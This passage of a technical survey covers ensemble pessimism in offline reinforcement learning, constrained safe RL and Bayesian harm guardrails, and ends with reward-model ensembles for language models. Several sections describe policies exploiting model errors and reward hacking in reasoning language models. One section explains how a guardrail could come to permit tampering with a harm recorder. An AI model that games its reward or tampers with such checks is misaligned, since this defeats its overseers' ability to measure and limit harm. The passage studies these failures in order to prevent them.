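| SAC, two networks | 16.2 | 0.8 |
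| CQL | 73.7 | 61.9 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 100.3 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 101.6 |

CQL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, directly lowers the values of unseen actions. On the hopping task, SAC-N learned to perform like the expert using data from a policy about a third as good, but it needed 500 networks to do so reliably. It needed five or fewer on tasks whose data contained a policy's whole training history.

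An and colleagues traced the need for large ensembles to similar slopes among the value networks. All the networks give the logged action the same value, and each is roughly linear near it. Suppose that, in some direction away from the logged action, one network's value rises by 2.0 per unit and another's by 2.1. One unit away, their values differ by only 0.1, and the minimum is 2 points above the logged action's value, however bad the unseen action really is. If the slopes were 2 and −2, the minimum would be 2 points below.

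EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) modifies SAC-N by adding a training term that makes the networks' slopes at logged actions differ more. It matched or slightly beat SAC-N on average with fewer than 50 networks on the hopping tasks, where SAC-N needed 200 to 500. On the most demanding of these tasks, 1,000 training steps took 44 seconds and 5.1 gigabytes of memory for SAC-N with 500 networks, compared with 31 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes for EDAC.

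EDAC helped most on a pen-turning task for a robotic hand, where the data was only 5,000 logged steps from human demonstrations. It scored 52.1, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N and 25.8 for copying the demonstrations. But on six of the eight hand tasks, neither SAC-N nor EDAC scored above 11.

Part of the disagreement among EDAC's networks comes from a training term that increases it, so the disagreement doesn't purely measure what the networks failed to learn. It acts somewhat like a penalty for distance from the logged data, though not a uniform one, since EDAC's policies chose a wider range of actions than CQL's.

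### Ensembles that predict what happens next

Other methods learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and train the policy on experience simulated with that model. The policy can visit states that the logged data doesn't contain, but it can also exploit the model's mistakes, for example by finding a movement that earns high reward only in simulation.

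*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) penalizes a policy for taking actions whose outcomes its learned dynamics models disagree about. It trains four models that differ in their starting parameters and in the order of their training data. For each state and action, it finds the largest distance between any two of the four predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulator sends the policy to an artificial state named HALT, which it can't leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted penalties total 99, counted from the step that led to HALT.

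MOReL's halting rule works much like a veto, because one dissenting model is enough to make an action unacceptable. But the rule responds to disagreement itself, whereas worst-case aggregation rejects an action only if some model gives it a low score. If all the models predict different but good outcomes, MOReL halts the policy, while taking the minimum would let it continue. If they all wrongly predict the same good outcome, neither method rejects the action.

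Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's value in the modified simulator exceeds its true value by at most an amount that shrinks with the simulator's errors. The main term is $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\alpha$ is the largest error in the region the method treats as known. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, values lie between −100 and 100. An error of 0.01 then allows an excess of 198, so the bound is almost useless, and an error of 0.001 still allows about 20. The proof also requires a guarantee that the error stays below $\alpha$ wherever the policy may go, and agreement among four networks doesn't provide one.

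In the experiments the gap was much smaller, and the value in the simulator never substantially exceeded the value in the real environment during training. Without the HALT state, the same procedure at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on three of the four robots its true performance could collapse after a few hundred more optimization steps. This is overoptimization with a dynamics model in place of a reward model. With the HALT state, performance rose almost steadily.

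Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a softer version at the same time. It never halts the policy but charges it for uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Because the penalty $\lambda u$ is subtracted from the reward, a policy can still cross a poorly known region if enough reward lies beyond it. If $u$ bounds the model's error, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, and the learned policy's return is below that of any other policy by at most $2\lambda$ times the uncertainty along that policy's path. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the $u$ they use in practice has no such guarantee.

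Kidambi and colleagues collected scores on 12 D4RL tasks, which averaged 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOPO did badly on logs with little variety, scoring 17.8 on one walking task where a method that stays close to the logged behavior scored 81.3.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on data collected for a different task. They took a log of a simulated cheetah learning to run, replaced the recorded rewards with rewards for jumping while running, and trained a policy on the relabeled data. The best run in the log earned 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO's policy earned 4,017, and the same method without the uncertainty penalty earned 2,971, with far more variation between training runs. MOPO's pessimism about the dynamics still let the policy outperform the logged behavior, but this depended on knowing the new reward exactly.

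Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated rollouts where its model is unreliable, which is equivalent to giving MOReL's HALT state a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

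### Shared and independent targets

In SAC-N, all the networks learn from one target, which already contains the minimum. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argued that this common design is flawed and can even make estimates optimistic. They compared two ways of training an ensemble, using the mean minus the standard deviation as the pessimistic score:

- With shared targets, the system computes the pessimistic score for the next state and trains every network towards $r + \gamma$ times that score.
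- With independent targets, each network learns from $r + \gamma$ times its own estimate for the next state. The system computes the pessimistic score only afterwards, when it updates the policy.

Shared targets can cause a pessimism penalty to raise the estimated value of an unseen action. Suppose the log contains actions at positions 0 and 1, and the networks extend a line through their targets to estimate an unseen action at 1.5. The penalty lowers the target at 0 by 4 and the target at 1 by 1. This raises the line's slope by 3, so at 1.5 the new line is 0.5 above the original. If the networks disagree by less than 0.5 there, the final score is higher than it would have been without pessimism.

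With independent targets, each network's errors carry forward separately. If those errors are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 4 and 1 at the two logged positions, the networks' linear predictions at position 1.5 have a standard deviation of 2.5. Subtracting this standard deviation lowers the estimate.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that, for ensembles of infinitely wide neural networks, the choice between shared and independent targets affects whether the pessimism penalty can change sign. With shared targets, the penalty is a weighted sum of standard deviations, and it can change sign because some weights can be negative. If each network has its own targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of the combined errors, so it can't be negative.

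They also simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear value functions. After excluding the cases in which training would diverge, they found 221 in which shared targets turned the penalty into a bonus for at least one state and action. Each problem had only 25 logged steps in a 60-dimensional space, so the result shows that the reversal can happen easily but is weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

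The MSG algorithm (model standard-deviation gradients) uses independent targets and trains the policy on the mean minus $c$ times the standard deviation, with $c$ usually 4 or 8. It can also add a term like CQL's that lowers the values of unseen actions. The hardest tests were mazes in which a four-legged robot must reach a far corner and gets a reward only on arrival. In the logged data, the robot runs along arbitrary paths, so the policy has to piece together a route from parts of different runs. The table compares MSG with published scores for CQL and for IQL, which avoids estimating the values of unseen actions.

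| Maze and log | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues picked the best settings of $c$ and the extra term for each maze, which inflates these scores somewhat. The comparison with shared targets is more informative because the programs differed by only two lines of code. In the mazes, shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 networks, whether they used the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation.

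On the simpler walking and running tasks, a shared minimum over four networks did as well as MSG. Increasing the ensemble to 64 networks made the shared minimum much worse on 7 of the 12 tasks but did not change MSG's performance. An and colleagues had obtained excellent results on similar tasks with a shared minimum, but they chose the ensemble size to suit the task. Both findings fit the idea that adding networks to a shared minimum mainly adds pessimism, and that some tasks tolerate much less pessimism than others. MSG sets the amount of pessimism separately, through $c$, so extra networks can improve the estimate of the disagreement without changing its weight.

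Adding networks to the ensemble helped in the large mazes, where the logs were varied, but made no noticeable difference on the simpler tasks, whose logs resembled demonstrations of a single skill. When a log contained only expert behavior, MSG also needed the CQL-like term. Ghasemipour and colleagues think this is because the networks can't estimate the values of poor actions without training on examples of them.

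### Cheaper ensembles

With 64 separate networks, MSG trained at only 11% of the speed it reached with a single network, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs from image classification and similar fields that need less computation. In multi-head networks, the ensemble members share every layer except the last. Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks put all the members into one network with several inputs and outputs. Batch ensembles share one set of weights and give each member its own small set of multipliers to rescale them.

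| Design | Speed with 4 members | Speed with 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 64% | 11% |
| Multi-head | 92% | 88% |
| MIMO | 90% | 61% |
| Batch ensemble | 72% | 29% |

The three efficient designs were competitive on the simple tasks, where batch ensembles did best among them, but all three failed in the mazes with most settings. Sharing parameters did little harm to Ahmed and colleagues' reward models, so the harm seems to depend on the problem. One possible reason is that a reward model scores a finished answer once, while a value network's errors feed into the targets for other states, giving the reduced diversity among members more chances to do harm.

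### Ensemble pessimism in later work

Researchers differ on whether to use independent targets. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used them with the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and reported that their method clearly beat other policies of the same type in the maze tasks. *A Tutorial* (2025) presents two networks with one shared target as a standard way to build in pessimism, and *GEM* (2026) trains all its value networks on a shared target and takes their minimum.

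The best results do not require large ensembles. *UNIQ* (2026) points out that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two value networks, can match or exceed EDAC. ReBRAC also keeps the policy close to the logged behavior, so it relies less on the ensemble. SAC-N, by contrast, still often needs many networks to perform stably, according to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *UNIQ* also objects to using the ensemble minimum, which in effect subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean value estimate. Adding networks increases that multiple by the same amount for every action, whether or not more caution is useful there.

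Leading offline methods such as ReBRAC and FQL still perform better with two value networks than with one. In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the second network worsened both methods on a large maze and on a manipulation task, ReBRAC more than FQL. The paper's own algorithm, ALBUM, uses only one value network. It replaces the maximum in the backup with a set of constraints on the value function, so its update never selects the action with the highest estimate. The ensemble offsets a bias that the maximum creates, so an algorithm that avoids the maximum has less need of it.

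### Errors that more data can and cannot remove

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. If a slot machine pays 0 or 10 with equal odds, a million recorded plays will show that it pays 5 on average, but they won't make the next payment easier to predict. This randomness is no reason for a policy that maximizes average reward to avoid the machine. MOPO would penalize it anyway, because Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any dynamics model predicts for the next state, and a good model of a noisy process predicts a large one. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that they tested only this measure of uncertainty. Other researchers later tried alternatives that use the whole ensemble. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, MOPO-style methods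 now typically use disagreement between models, which measures uncertainty due to scarce data.

More data from the same environment can remove that second kind of uncertainty. Once the log contains enough examples of an unfamiliar action, the networks converge on its value, because the log normally records the real reward, such as how far the robot ran. The theory behind MOReL and MOPO makes the stronger assumption that the developer knows the reward function, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out.

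Jin and colleagues' theorem assumes that the logged rewards come from the real task. A reward model for a chat assistant instead learns from people's preferences, which may favor long or confident answers. This violates the assumption, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't fix it.

Suppose labelers overrate a certain kind of answer by 1 point on average, and single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2. A pessimistic rule subtracts three standard errors from the average rating:

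| Ratings | Subtracted | Average error of the pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | +0.94 |

With 25 ratings, the pessimistic score is usually below the true reward. With 100 it is usually above, and with 10,000 it exceeds the true reward by nearly the whole bias. Extra data make the lower bound less likely to hold, because they shrink the penalty without reducing the bias. As ratings accumulate, the members of an ensemble trained on them also come to agree on a score that is about 1 point too high. A different kind of data, such as ratings from people who check the facts, could correct this error.

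*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied step-by-step reasoning language models as they moved from conservative offline training to further training online. It reports that stronger offline conservatism can amplify reward hacking online, when the policy reaches answers unlike the training data. Developers commonly assume the opposite, that a policy kept closer to its reference model offline will be safer online. The reward came from an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on its own resample of the same data. Offline conservatism limits which answers the policy gives at first, but it does not correct the scores the ensemble assigns to answers that online training finds later.

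## Worst-case constraints in safe reinforcement learning

Many tasks have a limit as well as a goal. A delivery robot should be fast, but it also has to avoid hitting people, and combining the two into one reward would mean deciding how many seconds a collision is worth. Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps them separate. The system looks for the highest reward among the policies whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

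$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

A constrained Markov decision process limits a policy's average total cost per run, $C(\pi)$. If every step in contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 such steps per run. If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the run, $C(\pi)$ is the probability of failure. Because the limit applies only to the average, a limit of 10 allows both a policy with a cost of 10 on every run and a policy with a cost of 0 on 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 on the other.

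### Permitted sets and their intersection

A developer who has to learn the cost may have $k$ cost models that disagree. Each model permits the set of policies whose cost it puts at $d$ or less, $\Pi_i = \{\pi : C_i(\pi) \le d\}$. Worst-case aggregation requires a policy to satisfy every model, so it permits only the intersection:

$$\Pi_1 \cap \Pi_2 \cap \dots \cap \Pi_k$$

Another model can remove policies from this set but never add any, so the best reward available stays the same or falls.

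The intersection contains only safe policies if, for every policy whose true cost exceeds $d$, at least one model estimates a cost above $d$. This condition is easier to satisfy than the lower-bound condition for rewards. For example, if $d$ is 25 and a policy's true cost is 40, a model that estimates 30 is badly wrong but still rejects the policy.

The intersection can also be empty. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, by Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), gives an example close to this case, with two actions, A and B. One cost function assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, the other does the reverse, and the limit for each is 0.5. The only policy that satisfies both constraints chooses each action half the time. If we lower the limits to 0.4, no policy satisfies both.

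A system in this position can switch to a fallback policy that developers know to be safe. Standing still is a good fallback for a warehouse robot but a bad one for a car on a motorway. The system can also take the option with the lowest estimated cost, which amounts to relaxing the limit, or ask a person.

### Learning a safe set from demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues found a case in which a system can satisfy every plausible constraint without training cost models. The system observes several safe policies, such as those of human drivers with different destinations and preferences. The drivers' reward functions are unknown, but the method assumes that all the drivers obeyed the same constraints.

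Let $f(\pi)$ be the expected totals of some measured features under policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted. The method, CoCoRL, assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features, $C_j(\pi) = \phi_j^\top f(\pi)$, with its own limit $d_j$. Suppose the demonstrations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ all satisfy the constraints, and $\pi$ is a mixture of them with weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1. Then

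$$C_j(\pi) = \phi_j^\top \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, C_j(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, d_j = d_j$$

so the mixture satisfies them too. The proof doesn't use the values of $\phi_j$ or $d_j$, so it covers every linear constraint that the demonstrations satisfy. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations.

The hull is also the largest set that the system can guarantee to be safe. For any policy outside it, some linear constraint forbids that policy but permits all the demonstrations, so the data cannot rule that constraint out. The hull is therefore the intersection of the sets permitted by infinitely many cost models, and a standard algorithm can describe it with a finite list of inequalities.

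Suppose there are three safe drivers. The first averages 4 minutes of speeding per trip and never drives too close to the car in front, the second averages 2 minutes of driving too close and never speeds, and the third does neither. Choosing between the first two drivers' policies with equal probability before each trip gives averages of 2 minutes of speeding and 1 of close driving, which must be safe. A policy with averages of 3 and 1 lies outside the convex hull of the three drivers' averages. The true rule might be that minutes of speeding plus twice the minutes of close driving can't exceed 4, which all three drivers obey and this policy breaks.

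Without the third driver, the hull would contain only mixtures of the other two. It would then exclude a policy with averages of 1 and 0.5, although this policy speeds less than the first driver and keeps a better distance than the second. The system has no information that speeding and close driving are bad, so it has to allow for a rule that requires a minimum amount of them.

A learned reward can't always replace the constraint. In the example with actions A and B, the safe policy chooses each half the time, so any reward that makes this policy optimal must give both actions the same value. But then always choosing A is also optimal, and that violates the constraint.

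Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator with a four-way intersection and on 100 random 10-by-10 gridworlds with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the system could visit only a limited number of times. They compared it with methods that infer rewards from the demonstrations and with an idealized imitator that picks whichever demonstrated policy earns the most under the new reward.

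In the gridworlds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. None of the reward-learning methods was safe. The imitation-learning method matched CoCoRL except when the demonstrations came from a gridworld with random moves and the test gridworld had none, where it violated the constraints. CoCoRL's inequalities still limit a policy's feature totals in the new environment, whereas a copied policy can produce different totals there.

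In the driving simulator, CoCoRL learned constraints from left and right turns and then drove straight ahead safely. It also stayed safe among aggressive drivers after learning among defensive ones. The reward-learning methods mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. With few demonstrations, the hull was small and CoCoRL's optimizer sometimes found no policy inside it, so the car stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards, and the idealized imitator still earned more on tasks like the demonstrated ones.

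The theory allows for much slower learning than these experiments showed. If the true safe set has 100 corners and each demonstration is exactly optimal for some linear reward, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of losing no reward after about 15,200 demonstrations. The safety guarantee holds even if the demonstrations are suboptimal, as long as they are safe and the features are right. A single unsafe demonstration can bring unsafe policies into the hull. The experiments used synthetic demonstrations that satisfied the assumptions, so they don't show what happens when the demonstrations come from human drivers who break the rules.

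### Learned estimates of risk

Without demonstrations, a system can learn a cost by trial and error. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a network, the safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, using only a signal that a failure has occurred. An extra training term pushes the critic to overestimate this risk by raising its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions in the recorded data. CQL uses the same term with the opposite sign to lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

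Before each step, the system draws actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how many failures there were in the previous round of training:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$$

Here $\chi$ is the highest acceptable failure rate and $\hat V$ is the recent failure rate. With $\chi = 0.03$, a recent failure rate of 2% and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.0001. If the recent rate reaches 3%, the threshold is zero. If none of 100 sampled actions is acceptable, the system takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

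In simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking tasks, the method cut the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Its reward was comparable or higher, even compared with a method with no safety constraint. A baseline with an ensemble of critics also brought failures close to zero, but much later than the single conservative critic did. A stricter limit reduced failures further but made reward grow more slowly.

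Failures continued even with the limit set to zero. The critic learns to predict failures from past failures, so its early estimates are poor. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The method is therefore better suited to a robot that can fall over a few hundred times than to a system where a single failure would be disastrous.

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, used several learned models of the environment instead of one cautious critic. Their algorithm, LAMBDA, samples models from an approximate posterior and simulates the current policy in each. It then takes the highest cost that any model predicts and, unlike the pessimistic methods for offline data, the highest reward:

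$$\max_\pi\; \max_{p}\, J(\pi,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p}\, C(\pi,p) \le d$$

Here $p$ ranges over the plausible models, and $J$ is the expected reward. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 18, 22, 27, 16 and 20. The average of 20.6 is within the limit, but the worst case of 27 exceeds it.

Optimism about reward makes sense for LAMBDA because it collects new data as it learns. If it overestimates the reward of some behavior, it can try the behavior and correct the estimate. It can also correct an underestimated cost through experience, but that experience may be an accident.

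LAMBDA was the only method tested that met the safety limit on all six tasks of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles. It used 1 to 2 million steps, while the older methods used 10 million on most tasks and 100 million on one. On three tasks, LAMBDA earned the same reward as a version with no safety constraint, and on a harder task it earned a similar reward. It also found safer and better-performing policies than a version that averaged the five models' predictions. But it never learned to push a box to its goal, which As and colleagues attribute to the robot's limited view.

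These results describe the final policies. During training, LAMBDA accumulated about as much cost as the older methods did. The algorithm enforces the limit by penalizing the policy for exceeding it and increasing the penalty while the estimated cost is too high. This discourages unsafe behavior but does not make it impossible.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning constraints from expert demonstrations. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method produces a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that level of confidence. It can also warn the user when there are too few demonstrations to reach that level, so they can collect more. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses the same problem and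 presents collision-avoidance constraints learned for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

### Asking a mentor before doing something new

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) asked how an agent could avoid disasters that its designers can't describe. Their theoretical agent starts with a large set of world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

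Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor choose its next action. To decide when to do so, it samples a world model and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor would get more reward in that world than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin. It also defers when every action has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward.

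Cohen and Hutter proved that, with enough pessimism, the agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Let $E$ be the event and $\mu$ the true world. The proof uses a second world, $\mu_E$, that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, much like MOReL's HALT state. Until $E$ happens, observations are equally likely in both worlds, so the data cannot change the worlds' relative probabilities. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

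The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world and $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ relative to it. If $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 99.99995%. If the mentor acts first for long enough that the agent becomes nearly certain of the true world, 99.995% is enough.

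The agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor: if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably need the mentor to take the first step towards an unprecedented success too. The agent's calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models.

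### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. It compares the guardrail to a committee whose members have different theories of the world. All the theories are consistent with the data, and one of them is right. If the member with the right theory is in the minority, the committee can vote to approve a harmful action. But the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as that member's prediction.

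If the guardrail used every conceivable theory, it would block almost every action, so it uses only plausible ones. Bengio and colleagues rank theories by posterior probability and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The table shows four theories about one action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share | Predicted chance of harm |
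|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 37.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 15% | 15.8% | 30% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 80% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail keeps theories 1 to 3 and estimates the risk at 30%. Averaging all four theories gives 9.6%. If the highest acceptable risk is 20%, the guardrail would block the action, but averaging would allow it.

The theorem states that if $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, the highest prediction among the plausible theories is at least the true risk at every step, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler result for independent observations from one fixed distribution. With enough such data, the guardrail needs only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, which is theory 3 in the table. They don't estimate how much data is enough, and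 data from an agent that changes its behavior as it learns doesn't meet these conditions.

They tested the guardrails on a simulated choice between ten actions. Each action gave a noisy reward, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. The agent had up to 25 steps and started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the hypotheses, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent.

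The theorem's requirement makes the guarantee hard to use even in this small problem. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and at values that low the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At high values of $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many deaths when its limit was 10% per step, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of dying. The limit per step has to be much lower than the risk the developer will accept for the whole task.

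### Guardrails for language models

According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), researchers have not yet systematically applied robotics methods for reasoning about approximate safe sets to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants. Two other 2026 papers take steps in that direction.

*CIVeX* (2026) checks the actions of language-model agents on computer systems, such as restarting a service or changing a database index. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the action's benefit under each of several candidate causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, and allows the action only if none of the bounds is negative. If the true graph is among the candidates and each bound is wrong at most 5% of the time, the chance of carrying out a harmful action is at most 5%, however many graphs there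 are. If one graph's approval were enough, ten graphs would each need a 0.5% error rate for the same guarantee. The 5% limit applies to all proposed actions, so if CIVeX allows only a tenth of them, up to half of the allowed actions could be harmful without exceeding that limit.

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) withholds an AI system's prediction if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. With a threshold of 0.7 on the increase in log-odds, it would withhold a prediction that raised the chance of harm from 1% to about 2%. People describe harm in ordinary language, and the system keeps several interpretations of their description. Bengio and colleagues had listed this as an open problem, because labeling enough examples of harm by hand is impractical.

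### When the true hypothesis is missing

LAMBDA assumes that the true model is among its candidates, as do the proofs behind CIVeX and both theoretical schemes. A worst-case rule needs less than this, since one candidate that predicts the harm is enough to block an action. That candidate can be false, as it is in Cohen and Hutter's proof. But these proofs give no reason to expect such a candidate to exist unless the true model is also included.

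Cohen and Hutter avoid the problem by allowing the set to include every world model that a computer program could simulate. The assumption that the set contains the true world is then much easier to accept, but the calculations become impossible, and the true world's prior probability becomes so small that the agent must be even more pessimistic.

If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations, as Bengio and colleagues note. Those theories may be wrong about harm. Suppose theory A predicts everyday observations slightly better than theory B but wrongly treats some untried action as harmless, while B correctly predicts disaster. If A's advantage averages 0.01 nats per observation, 1,000 observations multiply its odds against B by about 22,000. The guardrail then drops B and allows the action. Inverse reward design failed in a similar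 way when the true reward was outside its set of candidates.

Data can also mislead the guardrail when its initial set of theories includes the true one. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which an event counts as harmful if harm occurred and another in which it counts only if a recording system registered the harm. While the recorder works, the two theories make the same predictions, and a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both. If the first theory treats tampering with the recorder as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But once the recorder has failed, each unrecorded harm makes the second theory more probable, and the guardrail may eventually drop the first theory, which would have led it to block further tampering.

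## Evidence that ensemble members make the same mistakes

The worst-case guarantees in the earlier sections require that, for each bad option the optimizer can reach, at least one member doesn't rate it too highly. Whether an ensemble has such a member depends on where the members' errors come from. Networks with different seeds probably won't share errors caused by their random starting parameters, but every member may share errors that come from the labels or a common pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues examined this in 2023 by varying the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds separately.

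### Reward models that agree until someone optimizes against them

They pretrained five T5 models, a family of language models from Google, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed set a model's starting parameters and the sample of web text it saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

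- summarizing Reddit posts, with human comparisons of summaries as training data
- replying as a helpful chat assistant, with human comparisons of replies
- writing factually consistent summaries of news articles, with labels for whether one text follows from another

On held-out data, the 25 models of a given size performed almost equally well. The largest models picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

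The reward models differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining put the gain at 1.96 points, and models from other pretraining runs put it at 1.68. Judged by the models from other pretraining runs, the first model exaggerated the gain by 0.53 points, about a quarter of its own estimate. Scores from models with the same pretraining revealed less than half of that exaggeration. The true exaggeration may be larger, because models from different pretraining runs can also share errors.

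The reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

### The benefit of separate pretraining

An ensemble needs this kind of disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often the best of 64 Reddit summaries beat a summary from the starting policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

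| Reward models and rule | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Five pretraining seeds, median | 71.5% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

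Pretraining the ensemble members separately helped at every reward model size, while the choice of rule for combining their scores mattered less. The minimum beat the mean only at the smallest size, perhaps because small reward models vary more, which leaves more for a cautious rule to correct. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior overall. For the chat assistant, with the largest reward models and best-of-32, the minimum over five pretraining seeds won 79.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the mean over five fine-tuning seeds. The loss from taking the minimum was therefore larger than the gain from the extra diversity.

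Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did. The next table shows the judge's average score for Reddit summaries at KL penalty strengths of 0.03 and 0.01. The ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards. A lower score at 0.01 means that the additional optimization made the summaries worse.

| Size | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
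|---|---|---|---|
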